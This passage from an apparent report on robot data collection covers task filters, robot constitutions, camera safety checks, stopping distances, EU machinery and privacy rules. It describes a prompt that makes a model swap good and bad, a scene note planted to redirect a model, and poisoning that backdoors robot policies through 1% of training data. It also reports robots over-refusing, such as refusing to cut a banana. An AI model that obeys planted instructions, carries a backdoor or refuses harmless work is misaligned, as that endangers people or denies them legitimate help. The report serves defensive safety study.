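The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, or 55%. It also rejected 28 suitable ones, which matters less because the model can easily propose more. If nobody were there to catch the rest, the number of unsuitable tasks per 1,000 accepted proposals would be

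14/214 × 1,000 ≈ 65

compared with about 120 per 1,000 without the filter. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 40 and 110. The published counts don't separate unsafe tasks from impossible ones, so the number of dangerous tasks may be much lower. A one-armed robot that tries to peel a banana wastes an attempt but probably hurts nobody.

All 14 missed tasks came from the prompt for teleoperated tasks, and the operators refused to perform them. In that prompt, the model is told to propose complex, creative and dexterous movements and to avoid simple picking and placing, which makes it more likely to suggest risky tasks. The scripted picking routine has a much narrower prompt, so the figure of 65 shouldn't be applied to it. The figure is more relevant to a team that replaces the operator with a frontier model, because that team would still want varied, dexterous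 tasks but would have no person to refuse the dangerous ones.

### Scenes arranged to provoke bad proposals

In a second test, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should avoid, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They tried three prompts for proposing tasks, one of which asked for harmful tasks such as poking a person with a pen. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

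| Proposing prompt | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| With rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Asks for harmful tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

Adding the rules to the proposing prompt raised the share of suitable tasks from 18% to 70%, and adding them to the filter as well raised it to 83%. A filter without the rules did not help. The sample was very small. All the tasks came from the same five scenes, and the 83% is based on only 30 tasks. If people had judged two of those 30 differently, it could have been 77% or 90%.

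When both stages used the rules, the filter removed 10 of the 15 unsuitable proposals and 10 of the 35 suitable ones. It did better on the proposals from the harmful prompt, catching 34 of 36. Tasks that get past the rules in the proposing prompt are probably less obviously unsuitable, and a filter that applies the same rules is likely to miss some of them too. Multiplying the two stages' miss rates, as if they were independent, would therefore probably underestimate how many unsuitable tasks get through both.

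One scene contained scissors and a fire extinguisher. The filter rejected every task with the scissors because they were sharp. It rejected lifting the extinguisher as too heavy, but accepted rotating it to read the label. No rule treats an extinguisher as a hazard. A bottle of drain cleaner is light, blunt and not electrical, so only the general rule against injuring people would apply to it.

### Generating the rules from pictures

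Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to cover more hazards by having models write the rules. The process starts with a picture of an ordinary room. A VLM suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image model adds it to the picture. The VLM then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software combines thousands of these rules, leaving out those that repeat or contradict earlier ones.

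A language model can then amend each rule. It invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover that situation, and repeats. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark takes its questions from the same pictures and instructions, as well as from hospital injury reports and science fiction. A model's alignment score is the percentage of instructions it classifies as people do, as undesirable or not. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. To imitate a compromised model, they also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad while still obeying its constitution.

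| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' best reported result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the model scored only four percentage points higher with the longest constitution than with none, and part of that gap may come from the wording, because the model without a constitution answered a slightly different question. Long, specific rules help mainly when something has corrupted the model's judgement. A team that trusts its proposing model can use a page of rules, which people can read and correct. Even at the best normal-use score in the table, the model disagrees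 with people about one instruction in nine.

More rules can also make a robot refuse harmless work. In a live video test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret one. They offer theirs for research only, not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

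### Three ways a task can cause harm

In another live test, a person asked the model whether to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. The tool was a knife. The model allowed the action when a banana was on the board and refused it when a hand was there, although the wording of the request did not distinguish the two cases.

| What goes wrong | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
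| The task is dangerous | Putting a phone in a bowl of water | The instruction and the identity of the objects |
| The task is safe but the setting is dangerous | Moving a cup to a coaster when a laptop is in the way | Camera images, and sometimes a record of earlier events |
| The robot performs a safe task badly | Knocking the cup off the table on the way | Positions, speeds and forces during the movement |

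Text screening mainly catches dangerous tasks, and only if the text names the objects. It can catch a dangerous setting if the scene description mentions the hazard. It can't catch clumsy execution, because screening happens before there is any movement to check.

A model can recognise a danger and still accept the task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in a simulated household, where agents rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost nothing. Using a separate prompt only to accept or reject tasks, as AutoRT does, at least makes the model give a verdict.

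Teams can test with little work whether their own models refuse unsafe instructions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) measures how often six frontier models refuse four such instructions, and its developers had the test running with a first model in under two days.

### Checks that use the camera

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests current frontier models on all three kinds of failure to some degree, using a benchmark called RoboRisk with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks are dangerous from the start, but the instruction may be only to put "the item on the left" into the water. Others need a safer plan, such as carrying a cup around a laptop. In some, the danger appears later, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Further tasks test whether the model obeys a written note planted in the scene, or hands over a pan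 without accounting for its having been on the heat earlier.

When six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a robot arm, they caused harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. These rates don't apply directly to a model that only proposes tasks, but they show that a recent, capable model can't be left to screen itself.

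LEASH adds three checks, all of which use current camera images:

- The task check reviews the instruction before planning begins and can end the task.
- The action check reviews each movement or skill that the model proposes. If it rejects one, the model has to plan again.
- The commit check reviews operations that are hard to reverse, such as opening the gripper or pouring, just before they happen.

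Each check produces a safety score from 0 to 1 and allows the step only if the score exceeds a threshold. A team collecting data can set a high threshold for the task check, since losing a few good proposals does little harm. Speed matters more for the other two checks. When Zhu and colleagues used a general-purpose model, each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more checks, adding over three minutes. They switched to a faster kind of model that returns only a score or a choice.

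The checks reduced harm for all six models, and four of the models caused none on the real arm. If each of the 13 real tasks was run once, a true harm rate of about 20% could still have produced that result. The checks can also miss accidents during a movement. A proposal to move the cup may look safe, but the arm may clip a glass on the way without opening its gripper or pouring anything.

Some models became too cautious on the real robot when people were present, although they had handled similar scenes smoothly in simulation. A filter tuned only in simulation could therefore make a robot stop working whenever someone walks in.

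### Predicting danger before it happens

A camera check made before the robot moves can't catch a danger that appears afterwards, such as a cat jumping into a basket. To catch such dangers, a model has to watch continuously and raise the alarm in time. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which adds videos of accidents about to happen.

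When given a written scene and four possible injuries, three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They scored lower on judging how an action would change the risk, which is closer to what a task filter does, and the best score was 74%. Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

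ASIMOV-2.0 also tests the kind of judgement that AutoRT's embodiment rules require. The model gets a limit, such as a maximum weight, and has to point to objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. A model prompted to lift nothing heavier than a book may therefore still misjudge which objects are too heavy.

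For each video, the models had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of videos. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 centimetres in 0.75 seconds. Jindal and colleagues point out that smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse across the benchmark.

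Newer models may do better, though the public evidence comes mostly from their developers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest supervising model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. But its average error in finding key moments in videos of tasks was 0.96 seconds. Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its feature for stopping when a person enters is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

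Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues published a more independent test in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026). They gave three open models, Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, recordings from robots driving through buildings and crowds. The models had to label each of 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, using 2 to 32 frames of history. Some runs also included the robot's own motion readings and laser distance measurements, which could improve the results.

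Qwen classified the frames best overall and gave the most reliable confidence estimates, but InternVL was better at early warnings in several configurations. A model can label most frames correctly and still warn too late, because safe frames far outnumber those in the few seconds before a near-collision. Farooq and colleagues therefore also sorted the warnings into useful, too early, too late and missed, which is a better way to choose a model for this job than frame accuracy alone.

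The recordings came from only 25 drives, and none of the robots handled objects. The models also ran on saved data, so their warnings could not have stopped a robot. Before using one of them on a robot arm, a team would have to test it on recordings of that arm's near-misses and include the model's computing time when deciding whether each warning came early enough.

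## Keeping people safe while the robot practises

Task screening and camera checks will sometimes fail, so people near a practising robot also need physical protection. Practice is riskier than routine work because the robot attempts things it hasn't mastered. About three in four of AutoRT's attempts failed. A failed grasp can leave a glass on the edge of a table or knock it onto someone's foot.

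The robot's behaviour also changes with each update. Some new policies move the robot dangerously, as most of DrEureka's did when GPT-4 had to guess the simulated physics. People near a factory robot that repeats one tested movement have time to learn how it moves. If they learn that a practising arm always withdraws to the left, that may no longer be true after a weekend of retraining.

The risk grows with the number of attempts. Four robots might make 640 attempts in a shift. If one attempt in 10,000 ends in a violent swing of the arm, people nearby will be exposed to one about every 16 shifts, but a day of testing would probably not reveal the fault.

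### Layers of physical protection

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. For a practising robot, this means keeping people at a distance before relying on them to stay alert.

A barrier or closed room protects people whatever the policy does, as long as nobody goes in, but someone has to reset the scene. If a robot needs a reset every three minutes, a person opens the gate 160 times in an eight-hour shift and may be tempted to wedge it open. The Regulation requires movable guards of this kind to have an interlock, which stops the robot when the gate opens and prevents dangerous movement until it closes. If someone has to work with the guard open, a special mode must allow dangerous movement only under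 reduced-risk conditions and while a person holds down a control.

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm if the robot touches someone. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts that energy to a quarter. A force threshold like AutoRT's stops the arm when a joint meets too much resistance, but only after contact has begun. These limits give little protection if the robot is holding a knife or a bowl of hot soup.

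A motion filter is software that checks each command before it reaches the motors and blocks or changes unsafe ones. It can keep the arm inside a fixed workspace, as in PlayWorld, or away from a person the sensors have detected. It can't protect someone the sensors miss, such as a child standing behind the robot. A filter that uses only positions and speeds also applies the same limits whether the robot is carrying a cup of boiling water or an empty one.

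An emergency stop helps when the other safeguards have failed and someone notices in time. Under the Regulation, it may back up those safeguards but not replace them. Releasing the button must not by itself restart the robot. Software that automatically restarts a fleet's robots after faults therefore has to handle emergency stops separately.

Stopping a robot can also create a hazard. A gripper that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. The Regulation requires emergency stops to work without creating additional risks, which is harder for a robot that needs power to stay upright. In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance.

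A human supervisor can notice dangers that nobody planned for, such as a visitor leaning over the table to take a photograph. But under the Regulation, manufacturers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, such as watching robots for a whole shift. A person who watches five robots in turn, for two seconds each, leaves every robot unwatched for eight seconds at a time, long enough for a robot moving at half a metre per second to travel four metres.

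### How far away is far enough?

The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is how quickly the brakes slow it. Suppose a mobile robot drives at 1 metre per second, its sensors and software take 0.3 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second each second. It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, or 0.8 metres in total.

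A person may be walking towards the robot at the same time. The robot takes t + v/a, or 1.3 seconds, to stop. At 1.6 metres per second, a walking speed that safety engineers often assume, the person covers about 2.1 metres in that time. Including its own stopping distance, the robot has to detect the person from at least 2.9 metres away.

The table repeats the calculation for a lower speed and for a supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the stop button.

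| Robot speed and trigger | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, automatic | 0.80 m | 2.08 m | 2.88 m |
| 0.5 m/s, automatic | 0.28 m | 1.28 m | 1.56 m |
| 1 m/s, supervisor | 2.00 m | 4.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 0.5 m/s, supervisor | 0.88 m | 3.20 m | 4.08 m |

Halving the robot's speed cuts its stopping distance by about two-thirds, but reduces the distance needed between robot and person by less than half, because the person keeps walking while the robot stops. An engineer would also add the reach of an outstretched arm and a margin for sensor error. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the distance in the first row rises to about 5 metres.

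In most offices, a supervisor's reaction time would make these distances impractical, so safety has to depend mainly on a fast automatic stop. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision useless. A general-purpose model that takes 20 seconds to judge a scene, as in one version of LEASH, can approve a step while the robot waits, but it is too slow to trigger an emergency stop. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 10 metres before the model responded.

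The same calculation shows whether a gate needs a lock. If the gate is 1.5 metres from the robot, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second reaches the robot in about 0.9 seconds. A robot that takes 1.3 seconds to stop would still be moving. In such cases the Regulation requires the gate to stay locked until the danger has passed.

### Limiting what the robot tries

Reinforcement learning normally lets the robot try anything its motors allow. Constrained exploration adds a safety limit. In a common form, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a budget:

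maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ D

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is a cost, such as 1 for touching a person and 0 otherwise, and D is the permitted average cost per attempt. A policy in training may exceed this limit before it has learned to comply. Because the limit is an average, even a policy that met a limit of 0.001 could touch people 77 times in 77,000 attempts, roughly the size of AutoRT's dataset. That many contacts may be tolerable in a simulator but not in an office.

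A safety filter instead checks every movement. One kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. To keep a robot at least half a metre from a person, an engineer could set h to the distance between them minus 0.5. The rule is then

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant. The remaining safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its size, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the limit. If the policy's proposed movement breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest movement that complies.

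A robot one metre from a person standing still has a margin of 0.5 metres, so with α = 1 per second it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the person starts walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must back away at 1.1 metres per second. A robot that can't accelerate that quickly, or has a wall behind it, can't comply. The filter's guarantee therefore depends on accurate distance measurements, quick motors and assumptions about how people move.

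*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) applies this kind of filter during training. The method corrects unsafe movements and adjusts the reward to favour safe ones. Without the reward adjustment, the policy would have little reason to stop proposing unsafe movements, because the filter makes them harmless. The paper also proves that a filter designed for continuous time can run as a direct formula on the separate time steps used in training, so the computer doesn't have to search for the closest safe movement at each step.

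In tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid, the trained robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in real settings without a filter running. Ames also reports safer exploration and faster learning. These results support using a filter in training, but they don't establish that a humanoid can safely practise among people, who move, unlike the obstacles and stairs. A team whose robot practises near people should keep the filter running after training, because a policy trained to stay within a limit can still exceed it in situations its training didn't cover.

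### What the data will lack

These precautions probably leave a gap in the data. If the rules exclude tasks involving people, staff clear away hazards beforehand and barriers keep everyone out, the recordings will contain few examples of a robot behaving carefully near a person. A policy trained on them may reliably put a cup in a drawer without having learned to pause when someone reaches into the same drawer. Testing this inference would require counting how often people appear within the robot's reach in a collection's recordings.

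Later processing could remove the few examples of the robot stopping or waiting for people. An attempt that ends in a safety stop looks like a failure, and a system such as RADAR discards failures. An engineer who cuts pauses out of a recording to speed up the policy may also cut the moment when the robot waited for someone to pass. Labelling safety stops separately from failed attempts would preserve these cases.

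The log should also record the movement the policy proposed separately from the one the robot made after filtering. Imitation learning on the filtered movement teaches the policy to slow down, while copying the proposed movement teaches it to make the approach that the filter prevented.

Teams can collect the missing examples deliberately. A person can teleoperate the robot to demonstrate giving way to a dummy or a padded arm, and a simulator can add virtual people. Teams then need to test the trained policy near people, with the other safety layers still in place.

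### What the rules say about robots that learn

ISO has separate standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218, revised in 2025) and personal care robots, such as those that help people at home (ISO 13482, from 2014). A robot that practises kitchen tasks in an office may not fit neatly into either group. Following such standards is usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has officially recognised under its Machinery Regulation, the robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

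The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but this exemption may not cover a robot that practises for months in a working cafeteria. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer and must comply with the Regulation before using it.

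The Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy to have control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space. This is awkward for a data-generation loop, which is partly meant to invent new tasks. A team could define the space by what the robot may lift, where it may move and how fast, instead of listing every task. It is not yet clear whether regulators would accept such a broad definition.

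The Regulation also prohibits changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The safest way to comply is to keep speed limits, minimum distances and the motion filter outside the part of the system that learns. Retraining can then change how the robot picks up a cup without changing how close it may come to a person.

The system must also be able to log which versions of safety software people have installed and keep those records for five years. For software-based safety systems, it must be able to record data on safety decisions and keep that data for one year. Both records are meant to let authorities check whether the machine complies.

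Some machines also need an assessment by an independent body. The European Parliament lists six categories that need one, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with such systems built in. Both apply only where the learned system performs a safety function. A learned camera system that detects people and stops the robot probably qualifies, but a policy doesn't qualify merely because it learned to put cups in drawers.

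Lawyers and engineers still disagree about what "self-evolving" means. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that a model counts even if it stopped learning before its release, because its behaviour evolved during training. Under the recitals, the independent assessment shouldn't apply to software that can't learn and only carries out programmed functions. A finished neural network can't learn any more, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so the wording allows both readings.

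The European Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machinery rules. The company also reports that four industry associations, including those for machine tools and construction equipment, asked to postpone the two machine-learning categories.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

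Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because the AI Act's obligations were written for AI systems, and a failure in a system that protects workers can kill someone. But the new law requires the Commission to provide a consistent level of protection, and it delays the AI Act's rules for other AI-equipped products to the same date. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

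### When a retrained policy needs a new assessment

Retraining doesn't automatically require a new approval. The Machinery Regulation asks for a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a machine meets the law) after a "substantial modification". A software update can count as one if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- the change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
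- the machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes the change is responsible for the new assessment, but doesn't have to repeat tests on parts of a larger installation that the change doesn't affect. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover software updates the manufacturer already expects. A team that retrains every week should therefore describe the retraining in its first risk assessment, including the limits every new policy must stay within.

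The following examples apply these conditions to a practising robot. They are interpretations of the wording, since the Regulation doesn't yet apply and so hasn't been enforced.

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Planned weekly retraining within the same limits on speed, force and workspace | No new conformity assessment; internal tests and records |
| An unplanned policy that lifts heavier objects, so the robot needs a new barrier connected to its safety controls | New conformity assessment |
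| An unplanned policy that knocks over more glasses but needs no new guards or stability measures | Probably not a substantial modification |
| Retraining the camera system that detects people and stops the robot | Possibly a new independent assessment, depending on what the original approval covers |

The third row shows that the legal test can miss a policy that is more dangerous than its predecessor, so teams need a stricter rule of their own. Gao and colleagues treat validating new model weights, releasing them and activating them on a robot as separate steps. A team can then test the new policy behind a barrier first, then near people at low speed, and go back to the old version if the robot comes too close to anyone.

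### What injury records can show

To measure how dangerous practising robots are, researchers need to count injuries, near misses and the hours that robots spend near people. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with GPT-6 Astra, unsafe movements damaged equipment but hurt nobody. The trials show that such incidents can happen, but not how often they do.

An injury-free record from a small project is only weak evidence of safety. If nobody is hurt in n hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n injuries per hour, at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 robot hours without an injury, the rate could still be as high as one injury every 3,333 hours. At that rate, four robots each running 2,000 hours a year would injure two or three people a year.

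Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, member states had to supply accident data for its listed categories by July 2025 and must do so every five years after that, even if they have had no accidents. The data include known "close calls" as well as injuries. But the two machine-learning categories cover only learned safety functions, so an injury caused by an ordinary learned policy might not appear under either. By 2028, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, which could make such cases easier to find.

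Until better records exist, a team can learn more from its own near misses. For each safety stop, it should record the policy version, the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest person and the layer that caused the stop. If supervisors begin to catch dangers that the automatic stop used to catch, the team should suspend practice near people and find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

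## Protecting privacy and the integrity of the data

A robot must detect people to keep its distance from them, so its cameras film everyone who comes near. When the robot also collects training data, copies of the footage leave the building, and operators, annotators and other companies' models may process them. Each copy adds to the privacy risk, and someone could alter the files during any transfer.

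### What a robot records at home

In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that does household chores. 1X's *NEO* product page lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones and a memory that retains information about the owner. According to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), owners can also schedule chores for when they are out, so a stored schedule can show when the home is empty. An object map like AutoRT's could show where a family keeps its medicine.

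A home robot can operate without storing everything it records. Amazon says that its home robot Astro processes navigation data on the device and streams video only for features such as live viewing and recorded patrols. Once a robot has driven around a chair, it no longer needs the image of the chair. But training requires recordings of whole episodes, including failures, from many different homes, and the team must keep them for as long as it may want to retrain on them.

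Annotators, as well as remote operators, may see the recordings. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes to collect training data. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures and shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling firm said the sharing broke their contracts.

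Outside model providers may keep copies too. The *Privacy Policy* of World Labs, whose models generate 3D scenes, allows the company to train its models on content that users submit. A team should check such terms before uploading a photograph of a customer's kitchen to turn it into a simulated scene.

### What companies promise

If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it through a virtual reality headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the employee sees and hears through the robot. Each session also helps train the model that runs NEO. Smartmania describes in detail the safeguards that 1X promises, which have the following limits.

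| Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|
| The owner schedules each session and then lets the operator in | Other people in the home may not know about the session |
| Lights at the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected | A visitor may not know what the colour means |
| Software blurs people in the operator's view | Letters on the table stay visible |
| The owner can mark rooms the robot may not enter | The robot can't clean those rooms |
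| The owner can opt out of training at any time | The robot still sends some sensor data to 1X's servers during autonomous work, though 1X says it doesn't store this data |

People who are blurred in the operator's view may still be visible in the stored recording. A buyer should ask whether 1X also blurs the copies it keeps for training.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes an FAQ that includes the opt-out. By contrast, Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as describing to the Wall Street Journal a "social contract" in which buyers supply data so that 1X can improve the product. The two statements can both be true if agreeing to remote operators and agreeing to training are separate choices. But early owners who refused operators would lose much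 of the robot's usefulness, since operators controlled every task in the newspaper's test, according to Fortune (2025).

The written terms available before purchase contain much less. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who places a pre-order consents to the company's privacy terms. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025, version of 27 October) covers matters such as website use, payments and job applications. It does not mention the robot's cameras, its microphones, remote operators or training on home recordings. It lists rights to delete data and withdraw consent, depending on where the person lives, but sets no fixed retention period. Buyers must accept separate Terms of Sale at the time of purchase, which may contain more detail. Anyone relying on the promises about blurring and opting out may want to check that those terms include them before paying.

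Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, uses shorter interventions. When its Isaac 0 gets stuck, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and can see through the cameras on its head and wrists, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* reports that Weave says it collects no audio from this robot. These corrections reveal less about a home than an hour of remote cleaning does, but nobody can schedule them, because they happen whenever the robot gets stuck. Weave's later model, Isaac 1, moves around the home. Fox News reports that Weave's privacy terms let its robots record people nearby and let staff view the recordings remotely.

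The *Privacy Policy* of Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, treats anyone who uses the company's services after it posts a change as having accepted that change. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents, reads the policy as covering photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings, and as allowing Figure to keep the data indefinitely if it has a business purpose.

### Consent from people who didn't buy the robot

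1X's pre-order terms define "you" as the individual placing the order, so a guest, child or cleaner in the same home hasn't agreed to anything, and the owner's consent doesn't replace theirs. Some guests would probably refuse. In an informal TechRadar poll about a home robot learning from in-home data, 340 of 870 respondents called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy with it.

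Workers are in a weaker position than guests, who can leave. Embodied AI (2026) says that a person controls its factory robot AIR at the start of every job, that the company records every run for training, and that other robots can use what one robot has learned. AIR works next to factory staff, so a person who walks past may appear in data that trains a robot at another company.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The company must tell people why it is using their data, collect no more than that purpose requires and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The GDPR exempts purely household activities, so a family may film its own kitchen, but the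 exemption doesn't cover a company that trains robots on the film. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely, since refusing an employer may have consequences. A company that puts learning robots in an office therefore usually needs a legal basis other than consent.

American privacy rules vary more. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. It also reports that Sony couldn't sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, warned TechRadar that police or courts may obtain data from home robots through a search warrant or subpoena. Deleting recordings early reduces this risk too.

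For a robot in a home, a cautious team would ask every adult resident for consent, pause collecting training data when a visitor arrives, and leave out episodes that show children. The team would then have to get examples of careful behaviour near people from volunteers.

### Removing a person from a trained policy

McGee says that a model trained on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Training adjusts the same parameters on every episode, so no part of the policy comes only from the recordings made in one kitchen, and deleting those recordings does not change the parameters.

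The sure way to remove a home's influence is to retrain the policy without its episodes. If a company has data from 1,000 homes and 2% of them withdraw each month, retraining after every request would take 20 runs a month. A single monthly run could handle all the requests, but some people's data would stay in use for up to a month longer. Faster methods adjust the finished policy instead, but the company would then have to show that the home's influence was gone. This is difficult because the policy may have learned the same movements from other homes.

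A data-generation loop makes it harder to remove a recording because it produces more data from each one. One photograph of a kitchen may have become the first frame of a hundred generated videos, each with inferred movements and labels. Deleting only the photograph would leave those videos of the room in the dataset. The team must also consider any video model it adapted to recordings from that home. That model may be a greater privacy risk than the policy, because it outputs images and could reproduce part of the room, while the policy outputs movements.

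Withdrawn data can also influence later rounds. If a policy trained on data from the kitchen later collects episodes elsewhere, its behaviour there depends slightly on that data. Removing this influence completely would mean repeating every later round. A more realistic rule is to delete everything that shows or reconstructs the home, retrain without it, and keep episodes from other places.

Data is easier to remove before training begins. Sony AI's *PPML Privacy Notice* (2025), which covers a computer vision project, lets people object before the company trains on their data. A robotics team could similarly hold new recordings for 30 days before training on them, which would give residents and guests time to object and reviewers time to look for tampering.

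### How altered data could teach unwanted behaviour

Someone who can change the training data can influence how a robot moves without having access to the robot. Li and colleagues point out that developers typically train VLAs on demonstrations from varied sources that may be unvetted. The Open X-Embodiment collection alone combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a paper on open-source robotics, warns that a single malicious contributor can add harmful data to a shared dataset.

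| What someone alters | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The movements in an episode | The policy learns a different action for a familiar scene |
| A label | The policy learns to copy a bad outcome as if it were a success |
| Text visible in a scene | A VLM treats the text as an instruction when it proposes or judges tasks |
| A downloaded 3D object | The robot practises with the wrong weight, shape or name |

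Ordinary labelling errors tend to make a policy worse at its tasks, which people may notice, but deliberate changes can leave its normal performance intact. *AttackVLA* (2025) implanted a long sequence of unwanted movements in a VLA that otherwise performed normally, and tested such attacks in simulation and on physical robots. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reported hijacking a VLA's movements by altering only 1% of its training data. That would be about 770 episodes in a dataset the size of AutoRT's, or seven of DreamGen's 700 generated humanoid episodes.

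Describing the altered share of a dataset as a percentage may make an attack sound harder than it is. *!Imperio, smolVLA* cites an earlier finding that 250 altered samples reliably affected models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. That finding comes from language models, and one text isn't comparable to one robot episode. But if something similar holds for robot policies, adding more clean data won't prevent the attack.

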